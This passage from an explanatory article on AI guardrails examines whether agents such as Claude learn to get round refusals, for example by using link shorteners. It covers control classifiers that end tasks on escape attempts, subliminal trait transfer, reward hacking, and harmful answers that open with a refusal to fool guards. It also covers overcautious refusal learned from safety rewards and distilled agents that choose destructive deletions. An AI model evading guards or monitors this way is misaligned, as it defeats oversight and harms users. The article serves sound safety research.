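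The other cases resemble refining a policy, because Claude kept the goal and changed how it pursued it. But they don't necessarily show that Claude learned anything from being stopped. It may simply have kept working on the task and treated a demand for payment much as it would a broken link.

The link-shortening cases look the most like learned evasion. A shortened link gives the tool a different address for the same page, so it may get past a check on the address and still bring Claude the page. But a model can know about link shorteners from its original training and try one after a single failure, without working out the tool's rules from a series of verdicts.

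An experiment could separate learning from persistence by running the same agent many times from the point at which it was stopped. The agent would receive the real refusal in half of the runs and an uninformative error, such as a connection timeout, in the other half. If it used the same workaround equally often in both, it would have learned nothing from the refusal. If it used the workaround more often after the refusal, or went straight to it when it met the same restriction later in the session, it would have learned from the refusal. Anthropic's examples can't provide this comparison. As Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed or the share of runs in which Claude behaved this way.

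Persistence seems the more likely explanation for most of these cases, because it doesn't require the model to learn anything from being stopped. A model that already tends to work around obstacles would start the session with that habit.

Models can also learn from verdicts, as the programming experiment showed. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found that a model can use earlier verdicts to become harder for a monitor of its internal states to detect. The effect was strong only after deliberate training, and models without this training showed a slight tendency that did not defeat the monitor.

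### Ending the task

What an operator should do depends on whether the agent is learning from the guard's explanations or just persisting. If it is learning, shorter explanations will give it less to learn from. A persistent agent will keep trying anyway, and a vague refusal may make it retry more, because it can't tell whether a safety rule or a technical fault stopped it. A vague refusal also leaves out the information the agent would need to correct an honest mistake.

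Stopping the task deals with both possibilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The model cannot try a second version, and a person can examine what it was doing. This is stricter than comment sites, which usually let people revise once.

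If an agent is stopped at the first block, a false positive ends the whole task instead of delaying it by one step. In OSGuard, one of the two runs that ended after failed retries had been safe without the guard. Stopping at the first block would presumably end more safe runs, and it would also have ended the one run that feedback corrected. This policy makes more sense when an agent tries to break out of a test environment than when it clumsily deletes browser history, where it may only need to be told which entries to keep.

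Anthropic also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, the tools blocked every case in the October report. That test was necessary, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how the tools would handle a new workaround.

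Ending a session normally removes the guard's verdicts from the agent's context. But some agents keep notes or standing instructions that they read at the start of each new task. If an agent records that the guard accepts a certain kind of request, the next session begins with that lesson in context, even though the weights have not changed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats revisions to such lasting prompts as one way a system can come to exploit an evaluator's mistakes, alongside changes to the weights and selection among outputs. Wahi also shows that how far a system moves from its original behaviour can't by itself determine how vulnerable it is, because it also matters where the evaluator's errors are. A single saved sentence could therefore do considerable damage if it described a kind of request that the guard wrongly accepts.

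## Training a model on rewritten answers

Fine-tuning a model on a guardrail's log teaches it to write the approved answers itself. This has a more lasting effect than an agent's note about what its guard accepts, because someone can delete the note. Fine-tuning on the log is an easy way to do safety training if the approved answers are safe, but some will be unsafe, and the log doesn't show which ones.

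### An invented log

This example adds rewrites to the earlier one of 1,000 drafts, and all its figures are invented. Again, 100 of the 1,000 answers are unsafe, but now 80 of those are plainly unsafe, such as instructions for a burglary, and 20 are disguised, perhaps as a scene in a story. The guard catches 95% of the plain ones (76) and 10% of the disguised ones (2), so the guardrail rewrites 78 unsafe answers and misses 22.

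Suppose also that a tenth of the rewrites are still unsafe because the editor removed the alarming words but left the instructions. With 22 missed answers and about 8 failed rewrites, the log then holds about 30 unsafe answers, all marked as safe.

A model that reproduces this log will give unsafe answers 3% of the time instead of 10%, a 70% drop. But the guard will catch few of the 30 unsafe answers per 1,000. It should flag nearly all of the 4 plain ones and about 2 of the 18 disguised ones. If it misses all 8 failed rewrites, it will flag 5.6 answers per 1,000, down from 78. That is a 93% drop in flags, and recall will fall from 78% to about 19%.

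Users would see much less improvement, because the model has mostly learned to write what the guardrail would have produced anyway. The guardrail was already rewriting the answers it caught before the training, so about 30 unsafe answers per 1,000 reached users. After the training, with the guardrail still running, about 25 per 1,000 would reach them.

Recall falls mainly because some unsafe answers are harder to detect than others. If all 100 had been plain and every rewrite had worked, only 5 unsafe answers would remain, and the guard would catch 95% of answers like them. With the original mixture, perfect rewriting would leave 22 unsafe answers and a recall of about 25%, so failed rewrites explain only a small part of the drop. The example also assumes that the guard misses plain answers by chance and would catch most similar ones next time. If it always misses those kinds of answer, recall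 falls to zero, as in the earlier example.

Simple editors may fail more often than one time in ten. The word-by-word editor that Lek and colleagues tested left 39% of requests still flagged with its largest budget and 62% with its smallest. If 39% of the rewrites in the invented log failed and stayed in it, the log would contain 53 unsafe answers instead of 30. But an operator could remove failures that a second guard recognizes, and a language model that rewrites the whole answer should fail less often.

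The least realistic assumption is that the model reproduces the log exactly, because a real model generalizes from its training data. It might learn from the rewrites that burglary instructions are harmful in any form and stop writing the disguised ones too, or it might learn only to avoid certain words.

### Constitutional AI

The best evidence that models can learn the broader lesson comes from *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost any request. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model.

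After each answer, the software prompted the model to critique it according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random from a list called the "constitution". It then prompted the model to revise the answer based on the critique. In one example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it for those reasons. The model went through four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt.

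Bai and colleagues then discarded the critiques and paired each original prompt with its revised answers. They fine-tuned a model on these pairs and on ordinary helpful answers, to keep it useful. This model had not received the earlier helpfulness training.

Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models and chose the better answers. They found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only model that had written its training data. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm, and less helpful than either of the other two. The crowdworkers had played no part in the revisions, so this is good evidence of a real but partial improvement.

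The first revision usually removed most of the harm. A scoring model trained on human judgments rated each further revision as more harmless but less helpful, though Bai and colleagues warn that higher scores are less reliable. Many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were generally better than the first drafts. Leaving out the critique made little difference with large models.

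Constitutional AI differs from a guardrail log because the model revised every answer, regardless of whether a guard would have flagged it. If an editor had rewritten all 100 unsafe answers in the invented log, with the same failure rate, only 10 would have remained unsafe. A guardrail edits only what its guard catches, so it leaves most disguised answers as they were. (Revising everything helps less if the editor can't recognize disguised harm either.)

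Some later methods bring back a guard or judge. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a way to keep a model safe while developers fine-tune it for something else. The model generates safety examples, a guard called WildGuard flags the unsafe answers among them, and the model replaces those answers with refusals. Across four sets of prompts, WildGuard judged 0.6% of one model's answers harmful and 37% of another's. A second guard gave similar results, but both guards could miss the same harmful answers. In *SHARD* (2026), a model learns from its own reframed answers to sensitive requests, but only from those that a judge rates as more helpful than the originals.

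*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is a cleaner test because it used the same conversations and varied only how they were rewritten. Fine-tuning for a warmer tone made two of four models easier to trick into harmful answers. All four models became safer and kept their warmth when the rewrites made the users less agreeable and the assistant's replies warm but calming.

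Training of this kind doesn't protect a model against all later training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that had been trained using a constitution still learned to cheat when they were trained further in programming environments that rewarded cheating.

### When people checked the score

Bai and colleagues relied on human judges for their main results, but many operators would rely on the guard's own scores. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested how far such scores can be trusted. It used Perspective, the toxicity classifier OpenWeb also used, to evaluate three ways of making a language model less toxic.

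The first method filtered out of the training data any documents that Perspective scored as toxic, then trained a new model on the rest. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents. The second generated up to four continuations of a text and returned one that a separate classifier labeled harmless. The third adjusted the model's internal activity during generation to steer it away from toxic text. None of these methods rewrites text, but the first resembles training on a guardrail's log because a classifier's output determines what the model learns from.

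Perspective's scores fell sharply. Welbl and colleagues had the model continue each prompt 25 times and counted the prompts that led to at least one probably toxic continuation. Among harmless prompts, that share was 44% with the original model, 17% with the strictest data filter, and 1% with the second method added.

At least three people then rated each of 300 texts from every version of the model. Their ratings also showed that toxicity had fallen, by roughly as much as the scores had indicated. This is evidence that training on a classifier's choices does more than teach a model to evade the classifier.

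After the strongest measures, the raters judged that most texts Perspective still scored above 0.75 for toxicity were not toxic. Among the most strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

The invented log shows why this happens. If the guard also flags 2% of safe answers, it initially raises 18 false alarms and 78 correct flags, so about four in five flags are correct. After training, it raises about 19 false alarms and 5.6 correct flags, so fewer than one in four is correct. If the operator trains on the next log, most of its rewrites will be changes to harmless answers.

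Such false positives affect some people more than others. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about women and marginalized ethnic groups, and text in African-American English. Perspective still rated the filtered model's continuations of tweets in African-American English as more toxic than its continuations of other tweets, but human raters found little difference. An operator who trusted Perspective might have filtered more and made the model worse at this dialect for no benefit. Rewriting could have a similar effect if an editor kept removing harmless references to gay people and the model learned to leave them out.

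### Traits that pass through a filter

Training a model on a log with no unsafe answers can still pass on a fault. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another experiment, a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers.

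A guard can't catch this by checking answers one at a time, since no single answer contains anything wrong. The effect probably occurs because teacher and student start from the same weights, so imitating any of the teacher's output, even when that output is only numbers, pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's. Teacher and student could easily share starting weights when the training data is a guardrail log, since the model being trained may have written most of the answers in it.

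Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a more dangerous trait. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, had it plan routine tasks that required no deletion, and discarded every plan containing a word such as "delete" or "erase". Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. When the teacher was instead trained to take reversible actions, using the same format, its students chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of tasks, so the format explains a small part of the effect. The students still almost always obeyed explicit instructions not to delete something.

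Dang and colleagues suspect that the filter may have passed on some information about the teacher's habit. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans in the main experiment, so which tasks remained may have reflected that habit. A guardrail that rewrites bad answers instead of discarding them would avoid this problem. But larger models also passed on the habit when the filter kept most of the data, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

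Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 1% under another.

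These limits are only partly reassuring, because LoRA is popular for taking little compute, and a company's chatbot is likely to use the same system prompt when deployed as in training. A safety test that used a different prompt could miss a trait that users would encounter.

The effect also varies between models and traits. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) raised one model's rate of mentioning Donald Trump from about 0.06% to 78%, but found almost no effect of any kind in the model Ministral. Some student models even became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

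### Does paraphrasing remove them?

Rewriting changes an answer's wording, so it might destroy whatever hidden pattern carries a trait. This may depend on which model rewrites the answer.

Gisler and colleagues told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. A judge discarded any paraphrase that wasn't faithful to the original. A student model trained on the paraphrases of a dolphin-loving model preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer with a different model and a preference for tigers.

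These results suggest that a guardrail's editor can pass its own traits to a student through faithful edits, at least when both are the same model. Animal preferences are harmless, but an editor that developers had never tested for safety might pass on harmful habits.

Guardrails also depend on the reverse, a sound editor removing a faulty model's traits, and there is little evidence on whether this works. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing often failed to stop the transfer, but they paraphrased only the prompts and left the teacher's answers unchanged. Dang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a small experiment with shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. They replaced every command that gave all users full access to a file with a more restrictive one. The student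 still tried the unrestricted version first in 2 of 26 tasks, while the original model never did. Dang and colleagues don't rely on this result because it comes from a single test run and could be noise.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a deliberately planted trait could survive even when another model paraphrased every training example. They had designed their method of planting it to withstand defences, so accidental habits may be easier to remove.

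Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success by changing the training. They minimized

L = L(imitation) + λ(t) × D(original model, new model)

The first term measures how badly the model imitates the examples, and D measures how far its word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first third of training and then falls steadily to zero. In tests with worked maths problems, normal fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points. The penalty cut this to 0.85 and barely reduced what the students learned about maths. Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably get harmful tendencies to transfer, so they couldn't test the penalty on those. If the penalty were used on a guardrail log, it might slow the correction of faults the original model already had, since it holds the model close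 to its old behaviour.

### Why imitation finds fewer gaps

In supervised fine-tuning, training adjusts the model, π, to maximize

Σ log π(y | x)

over every request x in the log and its approved answer y. The answers are fixed before training starts. If none of them uses a particular disguise, the training gives the model no specific reason to adopt it.

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, R, of answers that the model writes during training:

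E[R(y)], with y drawn from π(y | x)

When the model happens to write a new kind of answer that scores well, training makes that kind more common, and the model then produces variations of it.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 uses a disguise that the guard always misses. A log of 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including one. A reinforcement learning run that samples a million answers will produce about ten, even if training doesn't change the rate. If these answers score higher than the safe alternatives, training will make them more common.

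Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, investigated why reinforcement learning often works better than imitation. The explanation they found most convincing is that checking an answer is often simpler than writing one, and trial and error narrows the search to behaviour that a simple checker rates best. This is useful if the checker is right, but if the checker is a guard that misses some bad answers, the same process can lead the model to produce them.

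In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on rewritten answers, then ran reinforcement learning with a scoring model trained partly on an AI's judgments of which answers were less harmful. The second step made the assistant much less harmful than fine-tuning alone had. But when they trained it for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

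Reinforcement learning can also build on behavior that a model first learned by imitation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to imitate a filtered set of solutions to programming problems and then went through reinforcement learning. The filter had missed some solutions that cheated. When the researchers removed those before the first stage, cheating stayed near zero throughout the second. The few unsafe answers that a guard misses may therefore matter little while the model only imitates, but much more if the operator later uses reinforcement learning.

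### Repeated rounds

Training a model to imitate logged answers becomes more like trial and error when an operator repeats it. In each round, the model writes answers, the guard passes some of them, and the model trains on those. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that fine-tuning a model on its own answers, after removing the wrong ones, approximates reinforcement learning updates.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves a related result. Let π₀ be the model that wrote the log, and let R be 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Setting u = π(y)/π₀(y) gives

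E[R(y)] under π ≥ E[R(y) log π(y)] under π₀ + a constant

Reinforcement learning maximizes the left side. Fine-tuning on the passing answers maximizes the first term on the right, which raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning score. The two sides are equal when π and π₀ are the same model, and the gap between them grows as training moves π away from π₀. Collecting a new log from the updated model closes the gap, which is why many short rounds follow reinforcement learning more closely than one long round. The result applies directly only to answers that pass unedited, because the editor wrote the rest.

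The table continues the invented example for two more rounds, with the same guard and editor.

| Model | Unsafe answers per 1,000 | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| After one round | 29.8 | 5.6 | 19% |
| After two rounds | 24.8 | 1.8 | 7% |
| After three rounds | 23.1 | 1.5 | 6% |

The rate of unsafe answers keeps falling, but very slowly after the first round. If the rounds continued indefinitely, about 10 answers per 1,000 would still be unsafe, all of them failed rewrites that the guard can't detect.

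Unsafe answers can become more common despite the guard if the way training data is selected favours them. Suppose the operator trains only on answers that users liked, and this makes disguised unsafe answers 20% more likely than safe ones to enter the log. Even though the guard removes a tenth of them each round, they become about 8% more common each round (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08) and roughly double in ten rounds. Plainly unsafe answers with the same popularity would almost disappear, because the guard catches 95% of them.

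Research on repeated retraining finds a similar pattern, in which models improve at first but then depend on the program that checks their output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes an image generator that started with only 500 handwritten digits and was retrained on its own output after a checker had filtered it. After 40 rounds, its images looked about as good as those of a model trained on the full collection. But the paper also proves that models retrained this way eventually converge on the checker's knowledge, including its biases. Making the checker stricter changes how fast they converge but not the result.

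Adding data that the guard did not select can help. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) retrained an image generator ten times on the 5% of its pictures that a scoring process selected. Its scores rose, but it increasingly favoured some kinds of picture over others. Training on an equal mixture of real and selected pictures made it more stable, and the scores still rose. But *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves that if the added data always has the same bias, repeated training converges to that bias. For a guardrail, suitable additions would be answers that people had written or checked, including some that the guard had passed.

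An operator can also start each round from the original model instead of the latest one. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for ten rounds with a planted preference for owls, passing only numbers from one model to the next. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed traces of the preference. Vo and colleagues haven't tested continuing each round from the latest model, but they suggest that the trait might then grow instead of fading.

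## Training a model with the guard's verdict as the reward

A developer can also use the guard's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of training on the rewritten answers. The model then has no examples of good answers to imitate, and it may learn to give a kind of answer that passes the guard but that the developer didn't want.

### Two rewards for the same model

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard, which labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team used its verdicts as the reward for training Qwen3-4B, a small language model that can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first.

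All the training requests came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, which includes both plainly harmful requests and disguised ones. The model answered each request eight times. The team dropped requests whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, because training works by comparing good answers with bad ones. This left about 13,700 training examples with reasoning and 6,700 without.

The guard-only reward depends on nothing but the guard's verdict. If t is the reasoning and y is the answer, then

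r = 1 if the guard labels both t and y "safe"

r = 0 otherwise

A "controversial" label therefore earns nothing. A refusal earns 1, the same as the most helpful safe answer.

The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score, h, from a separate model called WorldPM:

r = min(−10, h) if the guard labels t or y unsafe

r = min(−5, h) if the guard labels y a refusal

r = h otherwise

Here "min" means the lower of the two numbers. An answer with a helpfulness score of 3 gets a reward of 3 if it is safe and −10 if it is unsafe, while a refusal gets at most −5. The model does best with a safe answer that isn't a refusal, even when the request is harmful, so it has to learn to offer something else, such as safe information on the same subject.

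The team tested the results on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. They used Qwen3Guard to plot progress during training but kept it out of the safety evaluation in case the model had learned to exploit it. The judges were Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, and WildGuard, which also counted refusals.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
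|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Without reasoning: guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Without reasoning: hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| With reasoning: original | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| With reasoning: guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% |
| With reasoning: hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The guard-only reward made the model safe by making it refuse almost everything in the test. This is not evasion, because the harm is actually gone. Refusing was the easiest way to pass, and it was not penalized because the training included no harmless requests.

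The team doesn't specify which test requests the refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the 96.6% rate means about 2,135 refusals, so the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless requests. If it covers only the harmful ones, many of the refusals were appropriate.

The model had learned to refuse the kind of request that appeared in its training, but it kept most of its general ability. Without reasoning, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to ordinary requests, fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%, and its maths and science scores hardly changed. The hybrid reward raised the Arena-Hard win rate slightly, to 10.7%.

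Larger models may be less prone to this shortcut. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained models to answer safety-related questions about images, using a simple reward that strongly favoured refusals. A separate judge model classified 42.6% of the answers from a model with 2 billion weights as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% for one with 32 billion. A better reward, which also compared answers with reference answers, cut these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. Refusals can also become a shortcut when the reward comes from human preferences instead of a guard. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives overly cautious answers as one example of reward hacking.

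### Did the hybrid reward teach evasion?

After hybrid training without reasoning, WildGuard rated 98.1% of the answers safe and Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% safe. Qwen3-235B was also the stricter judge before the training, and the gap between the two narrowed from 17.2 to 11.6 percentage points. The remaining gap therefore doesn't show that the model learned to hide harm from guards.

The result looks less reassuring when measured by the share of unsafe answers that WildGuard missed. Before training, Qwen3-235B rated 52.5% of the answers unsafe and WildGuard 35.3%, so WildGuard must have passed at least 33% of the answers that Qwen3-235B rejected. After training, the figures were 13.5% and 1.9%, so WildGuard must have passed at least 86% of the answers that Qwen3-235B rejected. The invented log followed the same pattern.

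The remaining answers may also be borderline cases that Qwen3-235B judges too strictly. Human ratings could help settle this, but the team reports none for these answers.

Neither judge supplied the reward, but Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of Qwen3Guard, because the team had used another version of Qwen3-235B to help label the guard's training data. Any mistakes the two models share would make the trained model look safer than it is. WildGuard comes from different developers, but it has a weakness that matters when a model is learning to refuse.

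### Guards that mistake signs of refusal for safety

A refusal is usually safe, but an answer can contain a refusal and still provide harmful content. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that this combination is rare in the data used to train guards. WildGuard's training data includes 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless. In the data for another guard, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard could do well on such data by treating refusal language as a sign of safety.

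To test this, Feng and colleagues took answers labeled harmful and added only a short refusal to each. They tried three refusals on each answer and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they added three other sentences, including one about the capital of France.

When a refusal sentence was added to the start of each harmful answer, WildGuard stopped catching 37.7% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for the control sentences. It had caught only 67.4% of the answers before the addition, so the refusal hid more than half of those. The smaller version of GuardReasoner stopped catching 21.7%, compared with 5.0% for the controls.

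Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers failed on 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their control rates. This supports the training-data explanation, although the guards also differ in other ways. The smallest and largest versions of Qwen3Guard failed on 8.9% and 6.0%. Feng and colleagues did not test the middle-sized version, which provided the reward for Qwen3-4B.

In the same study, switching off a small share of a guard's internal components cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on accuracy for unaltered answers.

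Feng and colleagues did not train a model with any of these guards, so the effects described here are inferred. If a model writes two answers with the same harmful content, but only one also contains a refusal, a guard with this weakness may reject the plain answer and pass the other. Training would then make harmful answers that sound like refusals more common. If the guard's verdict is the only reward, a genuine refusal scores just as well, so the model may refuse instead. The risk is greater if another part of the reward, such as a helpfulness score, favours the harmful content.

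The hybrid reward's penalty for refusals might not close this gap. When an added refusal made Qwen3Guard accept a harmful answer, the smallest version of the guard also relabeled the answer as a refusal only 35% of the time, and the largest version 19% of the time. The other answers would escape both penalties. The Qwen Team's results don't show whether Qwen3-4B learned to write answers like these.

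### Harm in the judge's blind spot

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on training directly in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly with Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability p that an answer is harmful. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 − p. For other requests, the reward fell as the answer looked more like a refusal, so the models could not do well by refusing everything.

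In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model to stand in for the real goal and found that over-optimization, where training pushes too hard on an imperfect reward, follows predictable patterns. To find where the remaining harm was, Lee and colleagues looked for answers that Jev confidently passed but a separate judge (Qwen3Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) rated harmful. They tracked how common these answers were and what share of the remaining harm they made up.

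In the main Llama run, Qwen3Guard rated 10.3% of answers to harmful requests unsafe early in training and 3.0% later. The share of answers that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe but Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. These missed answers rose from 14% to 18% of the unsafe answers, because training removed a larger proportion of the harm Jev could detect than of the harm it missed. According to Qwen3Guard, missed harm fell in all 11 runs with this reward, though the fall was statistically significant in only seven.

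The outcome was worse when Lee and colleagues made the reward pass or fail, giving 1 if Jev's probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In two Llama runs, the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer still fell from 28.7% for the original model to about 16% for both trained models, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed the increase.

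A pass-or-fail reward gives the model less information than a reward based on the guard's estimated probability of harm. An answer with a 49% chance of being harmful earns as much as one with a 1% chance, so the reward doesn't push the model further from the boundary. With pass-or-fail rewards, all eight answers earned the same reward in 92% of the groups of eight answers to harmful requests, which left nothing to compare. With probability-based rewards, this happened in 70–75% of the groups.

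Lee and colleagues also trained Llama twice with WildGuard's probability as the reward. In one run, the answers that WildGuard confidently passed but gpt-oss-120b classified as harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. The rise in the other run was smaller and not significant. Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, as Feng and colleagues' results would suggest. Qwen3Guard detected no real increase and rated only 18 of 310 such answers from late in training as unsafe.

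This is the most direct evidence that training on a guard's verdict can teach a model to evade it, but it comes from one run and one judge, and nobody checked those answers by hand. Lee and colleagues did have two people read 200 answers from runs that used Jev. Of the 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% were labeled "harmful" in the final human review. The two readers often disagreed. The automatic judges had overstated this kind of harm by a factor of about seven to nine. If they were equally wrong about the other runs, the increases there would be much smaller than they appear.

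A stronger judge may not solve the problem. Jev confidently passed ten answers that people labeled harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two much more capable models, caught only one of them.

Rewarding safety alone also made the Llama model less helpful. An automatic judge preferred its answers to the original model's in 23% and 34% of comparisons in the two main runs. When Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness score for harmless requests, those figures rose to 59% and 53%, and the share of HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. Even with this score, Qwen2.5-7B remained less helpful than it was before training, and in one run it refused 70% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 18%.

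### Safe-completion training

OpenAI built helpfulness into the safety reward for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company's earlier models had learned to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. One of them, o3, gave the electrical details for igniting fireworks from a distance when the request was in neutral technical language, but refused when a request for the same details was worded more suspiciously.

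The new training starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 0 for a serious violation, 1 for a fully acceptable answer and in between for a minor or borderline violation. The helpfulness score, h, is higher for an answer that does what the user asked, but also for one that offers useful alternatives or explains a refusal well.

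Some invented scores show how this changes the model's incentives. A bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 earns 0.1, so refusing is no longer an easy way to get the full reward. Complete instructions for something dangerous earn 0 however helpful they are, while a safe overview with s = 1 and h = 0.6 earns 0.6. But an answer with slightly too much detail, scoring s = 0.8 and h = 0.9, earns 0.72, more than the safe overview. Whether the reward encourages small violations depends on how much they lower the safety score.

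Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT, and another model graded the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious. A reward that tolerates small violations could produce this result.

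Human reviewers then compared the two versions on 2,000 requests about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, and 87% of those from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers took no part in training, so their ratings are good evidence that the model had not merely learned to satisfy its graders. They could still have missed dangerous details in technical subjects such as biology.

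GPT-5's reasoning version also did better than o3. On 620 biology-related requests, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the two models differ in much more than safety training. Yuan and colleagues measured how severe the remaining failures were, but not how many of them the safety score used in the reward would have missed.

An outside campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, however, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and claimed that safe completion prevented harmful answers less effectively than the older refusals had, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports that the difference was greatest for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. This comparison can't isolate the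 effect of safe-completion training either, because the models differ in many other ways.

An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also suggests that safe-completion training was not enough to make the first version handle conversations about mental health and emotional reliance well. On a new set of difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version scored 0.273 out of 1, and an updated version scored 0.926 in October. On conversations about emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976.

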